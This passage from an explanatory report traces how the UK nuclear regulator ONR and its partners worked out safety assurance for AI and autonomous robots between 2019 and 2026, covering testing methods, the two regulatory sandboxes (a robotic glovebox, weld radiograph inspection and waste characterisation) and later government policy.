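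The next assumption is that the checkers can learn something useful by analysing the code. In the silo crane example, ONR wanted the source code analysed even for the lowest class of equipment. Conventional analysis can still find faults in the software that supports a neural network, such as one Adelard cited, in which an invalid number could make a robot accelerate uncontrollably. But the network's decisions depend on numerical weights set during training, so reading the program that runs it does not explain why it might mistake a shadow for a wall.

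Testing is supposed to make up for some of this, but a network's behaviour can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so it may pass two tests and fail on a case between them. Engineers also cannot trace a failed test to a faulty line of code and correct it. They have to change the data or retrain the network, which may introduce new errors elsewhere, and then repeat most of the tests.

Statistical testing doesn't require engineers to understand the network, but it takes many trials. To claim with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, they need about 4,600 tests without a single failure, and the tests must resemble real use. Adelard suggested reducing the number of tests with conservative Bayesian inference. Before testing, the engineers state only what they can defend, for instance that they are 90% confident the failure rate is below a certain value.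 They then choose the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement and update them with the test results. The method lets them use earlier evidence without exaggerating it, but they still need some that an inspector would accept.

Some of the confusion comes from ESS.27 itself, not from AI. Adelard found at least three ways to read the relationship between the principle's two kinds of evidence. Each kind might be enough by itself, the independent checks might concentrate on weak points in the production evidence, or the production evidence might concern only the process while the checks show that the software is fit for use. Because ONR had not explained its reasoning, Adelard struggled to work out what an equivalent for machine learning would have to achieve.

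Another principle requires licensees to understand their safety systems, but it is unclear what that means for a network. Adelard proposed three levels of understanding. At the lowest, the licensee knows how reliable the system is and whether it keeps learning. At the middle level, the licensee also knows the broad reasons for the system's decisions and the limits of its training data, for example that a robot was never trained in snow. At the highest, the licensee can follow individual decisions in detail, which Adelard thought impossible for most commercial products in 2021.

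Under principle EHF.2, designers should depend as little as possible on people to keep a plant safe. Adelard suspected that this assumes equipment is more reliable than people, which may not be true of machine learning. The principle is also in tension with the white paper's advice to keep a human operator as a backup. The principles are fairly clear about systems that keep learning after deployment: ESS.15 allows changes to a safety system's logic or data only through secure, strictly controlled maintenance.

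### What had changed by 2026

There are now more standards for AI, including a 2024 international document on its use in safety functions and another for road vehicles. But Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes these standards as too immature to be a solid foundation for assessment. The 2021 study allowed one to two years for the first phase of research and preparation, but five years later Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in that phase.

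Tools can prove that the code running a network is free of certain errors, but Adelard's 2026 report found that checks on the trained network are often limited to testing it from the outside. It concluded that an AI component could not yet match the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest applications. Adelard expected fully autonomous AI to be limited to uses where every possible action is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space. This is close to Method 1, except that the robot is constrained by walls instead of whiskers. These findings concern machine learning and do not rule out a rule-based controller like the one in Method 2.

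### Are the rules holding robots back?

A review published before most of this work was more optimistic. Pritchard, Asgari and Farrell (2019), in *Review of Regulatory Issues of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, compared civil nuclear regulation with the rules for aviation, shipping and cars. They found that ONR's goal-setting rules "do not appear to be hindering" the use of robots, but they wanted ONR to work with others on guidance that classified robots by their degree of autonomy, and to be more prescriptive about it, as the maritime sector had proposed.

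In 2021 Adelard sketched a scheme of this kind, which combined a robot's autonomy with the importance of its task to give four levels of difficulty. Software that only advised on a highly critical task would get the same level as software with full control of an unimportant one. By 2026 Adelard had decided against fixed levels, because the difficulty depends so much on how well people can understand and test the particular AI, and the techniques for doing so are changing quickly.

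The 2019 review does not settle the regulatory uncertainty that site operators have described. According to ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), a funding proposal, licensees and others in the industry identified this uncertainty as a barrier in discussions that included robotics workshops in 2021 and 2024. They saw a new technology as a greater risk to a project than a conventional one. ONR acknowledged that this was stifling innovation for reasons other than safety or security.

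Both accounts can be true, because goal-setting rules allow a licensee to propose an autonomous robot but do not specify in advance how much evidence will be enough. In its proposal, ONR suggested some criteria for judging whether an AI application is ready, including independent safety guards and a good understanding of how the AI can fail. These were ideas to explore with industry in a regulatory sandbox (a structured trial of a proposed use), not new requirements.

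### Later meetings with researchers

Universities have continued to discuss these questions with regulators. In 2024 the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy began a project on the safe use of AI in nuclear decommissioning, funded by the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration (RAICo). The university's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes an event where the centre presented its safety work on a robotic arm to regulators and people from industry.

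On 2 September 2024, the University of Manchester hosted a workshop on safety assurance in the early development of robots. ONR took part with five other bodies, which cover workplace safety, railways, shipping, the environment and civil aviation. The organisers came from CRADLE, a Manchester research centre that works on robots for demanding environments. They planned to develop "assurance patterns", standard pieces of a safety argument that developers can adapt to a new robot. The argument for a simple guard would be a good candidate, since much of it stays the same whatever software the robot runs. Each site and task would still need its own hazard analysis.

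## What has ONR itself done about AI since then?

In March 2022, the month of the RAIN Hub's last workshop, ONR and the Advanced Nuclear Skills and Innovation Campus convened a panel of experts on the regulation of AI. At its first meeting, the panel decided it would learn more from particular uses than from AI in general. Its members prepared examples for the second meeting, scored them and picked two. In one, AI helps engineers judge the condition of plant structures, and in the other it controls robot arms in a glovebox.

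These became the subjects of a regulatory sandbox, the world's first in nuclear regulation. ONR ran it with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England. A government fund for regulators paid £170,950, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), and an industry research forum paid for Adelard to take part.

### How the first sandbox worked

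ONR and the Environment Agency published the final report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, in November 2023. It describes four steps. The participants started with a problem statement, which set out what the AI would do, how it would help and why industry struggled to use it. Adelard then drafted a mock case for safety, security and the environment. Its top claim was that the whole system would be acceptable on all three counts. It supported this with claims that the requirements were properly defined, that the system met them at the start and that it would go on meeting them.

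At a "sprint" workshop, regulators and industry challenged the statement and the mock case, and chose four topics for each use. Smaller groups then held "deep dive" workshops on each topic, asking what evidence a licensee would need, whether it would probably be able to get it, and whether anything would bar the AI under the current rules.

The results are expert judgements, because the participants did not build or test anything. ONR and the Environment Agency described them as findings, not formal regulatory positions.

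### The robotic glovebox

The original proposal was to use AI to optimise the robot's movements. Participants in the sprint workshop found this too vague and too simple, so they made it harder. In the new version, robot arms take over from technicians who process highly radioactive material by hand. The robot has two modes. In one, a person controls the arms remotely while the AI pushes back on the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the robot does the whole task and a person supervises from a distance.

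The group did not think a licensee could yet claim a failure probability for the AI itself, and worried that attaching a number would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have serious consequences, the report advises assuming a failure probability of 1 for the AI. The rest of the system then has to provide the reliability, as the whiskers did for the pond boat.

Most of the evidence the group thought obtainable therefore concerned the wider system. The main engineering change for autonomous operation was to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the arms might exert in a fault. Either that or weaker arms would address the 2019 workshop's worry about robots breaking through older containment. The group also suggested dividing tasks into small movements, having a system without AI confirm them one at a time, and watching for side effects such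 as extra dust or waste.

Evidence about the AI's software would be harder to get. For claims of lower reliability, the group thought a robot's record of many hours of use in industry could count towards production excellence. This is compatible with Anderson's doubts about such records if the record is only part of the evidence.

The group wanted the operator to step in only when the AI had failed. By then the system should have put itself into a safe state, leaving the operator enough time to make an informed decision. The findings do not define a safe state for a glovebox, where stopping may not be safe if, for example, the arm is holding an open container. According to notes from the sprint workshop, a strong robot might also change the form of the material or introduce something that makes a nuclear chain reaction more likely, but the findings do not cover this.

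The group last considered how an AI's performance could change over time. Ageing motors or different lighting could affect it, so some tests that manufacturers normally carry out at the factory may have to take place on site. The group recommended locking the algorithms and monitoring for drift. Like the RAIN Hub's white paper, the group opposed systems that keep learning, which it thought a licensee would probably be unable to justify for safety purposes. It also suspected a gap in good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI in service.

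The sandbox was also due to receive a safety case for a real glovebox project. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues (2024) described a robotic glovebox under development that would use AI to help prepare and process nuclear material. They built a safety case for the initial design with SACE, the University of York's method for assuring autonomous systems in complex environments, and were providing it to ONR. The safety case was an example for discussion, and ONR did not approve the robot. Slides by UKAEA (2024) describe the work on this glovebox, part of the RAICo programme, as the first of its kind.

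The University of York followed this in 2025 with a hazard analysis of a glovebox robot whose controller learns by trial and error. The resulting safety requirements include classifying and placing objects correctly, handling them safely and keeping the glovebox intact. Strong containment can help keep the glovebox intact, but correct classification depends on the learned software or a separate check of its output.

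### Findings that apply to other robots

The other application in the sandbox was an AI system that looks for defects in plant structures. Human inspectors have about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. The system might at first advise the inspectors and later decide which inspections they could skip. The important topics for this system differed so much from those for the glovebox that ONR and the Environment Agency saw advantages in regulating AI by principles instead of detailed rules.

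They recommended introducing AI in phases, to build experience before giving it more responsibility. The level of caution needed depends on how much authority the AI has, how serious a failure would be and whether the system keeps learning.

When a licensee moves an AI system to a new task, it should assume that the existing training data is no longer adequate unless it can show otherwise. This limits the savings from reusing a robot, because even an identical machine might need new data and tests for the next glovebox.

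### The same principles as other technology

In April 2024, ONR explained its general approach in a response to the government's white paper on AI regulation. ONR (2024) wrote that AI "is subject to the same regulatory principles as any other technology". How much a licensee must explain depends on the safety claim it makes. If conventional measures can control the risk alongside the AI, the licensee need only show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm. ONR would expect a much fuller explanation if the AI itself performed a critical function. At the time, nobody in the civil nuclear sector had used AI to perform a critical safety or security function.

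ONR listed the RAIN Hub among its collaborations in this response. It credited the programme with improving licensees' understanding of how to use robots and AI and how to structure the safety arguments.

In September 2024, ONR and the nuclear regulators of the United States and Canada published a joint paper on AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the 27-page paper covers human factors, adding AI to existing nuclear systems, and managing the AI from design to deployment. The regulators sort AI systems into four categories by the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy. An autonomous robot that could cause a serious accident would fall into the most demanding category.

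The paper also warns that people may trust an AI system so completely that they stop checking it. The regulators nevertheless concluded that good management could avoid or mitigate the negative consequences "for many applications", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. These principles are high-level, so they do not specify how much evidence a licensee should collect.

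### Welds, sludge and mixed waste

ONR (2025) announced a government grant of £261,028 for a second sandbox, which ran for seven months from September 2025. ONR (2026) published the results in May 2026 and reported that more than 20 people from ten organisations took part. ONR wanted to shift attention gradually from AI with little autonomy or importance for safety to more ambitious uses.

ONR's report *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two uses of computer vision, based on applications that four companies were considering. Both rely on supervised machine learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. Each model would do a single task and would not keep learning once in use.

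Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station wanted AI to examine radiographs of welds (X-ray-like images that show hidden defects). One AI component would separate defect-free images from those with defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A human radiographer would review all the images with actionable defects but only a sample of the rest. The target was the current industry standard of a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, demonstrated with 95% confidence.

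Statistically, this is a modest target. A system could meet it by finding all 29 of 29 independent test defects, because a system with a 90% detection rate would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). But careful manufacturers make few bad welds, so training examples are scarce. ONR suggested considering at the outset whether data from other applications or synthetic images would be suitable.

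Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services, which decommissions old reactor sites, contributed the other use, characterising nuclear waste. In one version, a camera films drops of waste sludge and the AI estimates how runny the sludge is from the drops' changing shape. It then advises an operator how much to put in a storage container. The provisional target was to characterise at least two-thirds of drops correctly. The developers had no training data yet and would probably create it by dropping materials with known properties. Sellafield Ltd's published figure for the potential saving is £100 million to £500 million.

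In the other version, AI identifies particular items by sight so that intermediate-level waste can be separated from low-level waste. Operators now do this by eye and check the items with a gamma-ray detector, and they have sent no waste to the wrong place. The aim was to work faster while keeping that record. The AI detected about 80% of the items.

A gamma-ray detector is a promising safeguard for a classifier because it measures radioactivity directly instead of interpreting a picture. But the report describes using it to verify items the AI has identified. If it scans only those, it cannot catch the items the AI misses, which at an 80% detection rate would be about 20 in every 100. To match the present record, the licensee would have to scan the remaining waste too or find some other check.

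### Technical findings from the second sandbox

ONR found that in some of the proposed uses, the AI played little part in the operation and other steps would partly make up for its failures. That made the safety argument easier, but those uses provide less evidence about AI that does important safety work.

ONR thought that established risk assessment methods would still work, but that unpredictable failures and incomplete requirements would make them harder to apply to AI. Licensees must also compare the AI with other options over its whole lifetime, often with little real-world data.

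They need to decide early how to balance false alarms against missed detections. A more sensitive weld inspector finds more defects but sends more good welds for unnecessary work, while a less sensitive one saves time but may leave a weld that leaks.

After installation, a planned upgrade or a gradual shift in the data can invalidate the original evidence. ONR recommended a method for judging which changes matter, in proportion to their effect on safety, and did not think every change required complete revalidation. Making that judgement could be difficult with a commercial product, because the supplier may regard the necessary information as its intellectual property. The licensee also needs enough expertise to question what it buys, and ONR said such expertise was currently limited in the nuclear sector.

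People who rely on AI may also lose the skills to do the work themselves. ONR considered this particularly important where a person makes the final decision or must take over if the AI is unavailable. Losing these skills weakens the case for using a human operator as a robot's backup, since someone who rarely practises a task may do it badly in an emergency.

ONR suggested learning from trials and early operation of new systems, provided the systems can fail safely. In a waste-sorting plant, operators could begin with strict controls, measure the false alarms and missed items, and relax any controls that proved unnecessary. Designers would have to allow for such changes from the start.

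### No fundamental obstacle

ONR's main conclusion was that it had found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. This is useful to licensees who feared ONR would reject AI on principle. But ONR based this conclusion on limited information, and whether either use could meet the safety and environmental requirements would depend on the detailed design. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and an independent regulatory team would assess any real application.

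ONR also said the project had confirmed that Britain's goal-setting rules were suitable for AI. But ONR was assessing its own framework, and the examples were fairly easy tests because they all used AI to interpret images. They didn't cover the harder problem from the 2023 glovebox, which was how to justify a robot that chooses its own movements.

Nuclear operators still have little practical experience with AI. Sellafield Ltd's *AI Strategy* reports that AI is already in use at Sellafield, but ONR's 2026 report found only limited examples in nuclear operations internationally, particularly where AI supports safety functions.

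### Where to start with autonomy

The two research reports that Adelard completed for ONR in March 2026 are more specific about which uses should come first. Adelard proposed starting with AI that has minimal effect on safety, such as software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, followed by AI with some safety role whose behaviour conventional guards can reliably limit. A robot with a simple independent guard, like the pond boat, would fit the second group.

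AI that is harder to monitor would come later, and only where the consequences of failure are tolerable. Adelard's examples include a fully autonomous system that can fall back to a safe state, with a simpler, more understandable model that can block its decisions. The last group is AI whose failure would significantly affect safety. Adelard thought tight restrictions might make this use justifiable, but could also remove the advantage over conventional equipment.

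Adelard's ranking also depends on whether anyone would notice a failure. A robot that puts waste in the wrong drum may go unnoticed for some time, unlike one that stops moving. Human supervision does not always solve this. Adelard warned that organisations sometimes put a person in the loop mainly to take the blame, then expect that person to resolve errors that are hard to see or explain. It recommended developing assurance methods for AI that has only limited control before attempting full autonomy.

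In its summary of this research, ONR accepted that nobody had yet found suitable ways to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences. But it saw signs that a suitable design of the system around the AI could make an adequate safety demonstration possible in some applications.

### Government policy and guidance for inspectors

Government policy now favours faster adoption of AI. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review led by John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations, all of which the UK government accepted in March 2026. Recommendation 41 calls for a digital programme to increase the nuclear industry's use of technologies including AI, but it does not settle what evidence a safety case for AI should contain. The taskforce also cited the sandbox run by ONR and the Environment Agency as a success.

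ONR planned to finish a handbook for future sandboxes by the end of 2026 and to review its second sandbox with its partners in early 2027. Both sandboxes depended on competitive government grants, which may not arrive when industry needs them, so ONR is considering industry funding and exercises that industry would run itself.

Formal guidance has been slower to appear. In April 2024 ONR promised that its inspectors would have new guidance on regulating AI within twelve months. The list of informative documents on AI in its 2026 sandbox report includes the joint paper, Adelard's research and publications from other bodies, but no ONR guide for inspectors. ONR had also expected the International Atomic Energy Agency to publish a document in late 2024 on AI safety in nuclear power plants. In April 2026 the agency was still preparing a document on the safety and security of AI in the nuclear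 industry.
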